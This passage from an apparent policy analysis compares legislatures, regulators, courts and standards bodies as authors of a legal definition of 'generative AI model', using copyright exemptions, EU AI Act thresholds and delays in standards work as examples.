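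The rulemaking is an encouraging model for working out the details of a generative AI definition, but a less useful one for the larger choice of which models to cover. The exemption limits who may mine, why, and with what safeguards, but does not define text and data mining or distinguish between types of model. The Librarian does not decide when mining infringes copyright. Instead, the Register predicts what courts would consider fair use, drawing on rulings such as those on HathiTrust and Google Books. A power to define "generative AI model" in a payment law would give officials much more discretion, with far more money at stake.

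Courts can also review these exemptions. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed medical equipment makers to challenge an exemption that let others break digital locks to repair the equipment.

The Copyright Office's independence is less secure than its procedures. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Register, Shira Perlmutter, a day after her office published a draft of its report on generative training, and she sued. If a president can replace the person who writes the definition, developers and authors have reason to expect the definition to change after an election.

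### Speed, accountability and legal durability

| Who writes the definition | Speed in practice | Who answers for it | Legal durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | AI Act took over three years, with its first amendment two years later | Elected members | Strong |
| Regulator with express power | Section 1201 exemptions change every three years | Appointed officials, whom legislators can overrule | Good, if the rule stays within the power |
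| Regulator issuing guidelines | 10²³ mark took three months from consultation | Appointed officials | Weak, because a court can disregard them |
| Courts | ROSS took six years from lawsuit to appeal ruling | Judges, subject to appeal | Strong in the region the court covers, but narrow |
| Standards body | One EU standard in more than three years | The body's members | None, unless a law refers to the standard |

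Standards bodies have the engineers to write a definition, but they have been slow. The Commission asked the European standards organisations for AI Act standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The internet engineers' draft vocabulary for crawlers defined search sensibly, but nobody has to follow it.

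Judges can decide cases without a general definition, but the wait for a ruling can matter more to a small company than the outcome. ROSS had closed long before the court ruled on its case.

A legislature can also combine these methods. It could decide which harm the rule addresses and what developers must do, and delegate only the tests and examples, which would expire as section 1201 exemptions do. The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold works roughly this way, since legislators set it and its consequences and let the Commission adjust it. American courts would probably uphold such an arrangement if Congress made the delegation explicit.

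Whether to delegate updates to a regulator depends partly on how fast definitions go out of date, which researchers could measure. They could apply California's 2024 definition to a sample of systems released in each later year and count how many it classifies contrary to the law's purpose. If it misclassified 2% of systems after five years, legislators could manage the updates themselves, but a rate of 30% would be a strong argument for a regulator.

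Another experiment could test whether the disputed cases are technical questions. Engineers who work for publishers and engineers who work for developers would classify the same fifty systems, using the same statement of the law's purpose. If the two groups agree on nearly all of them, officials can safely set the boundary. If they split by employer, the disagreement is about who should be paid, and elected legislators should settle it rather than a regulator.

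Evidence on lobbying is easier to collect, because regulators usually publish the responses to their consultations. A researcher could check who asked the Commission to raise its threshold from 10²² to 10²³. If the requests came mainly from companies with models between the two thresholds, the change would look less like an attempt to correct an error. The researcher would also need to trace amendments in a legislature, since lobbying there may be just as effective and harder to see.
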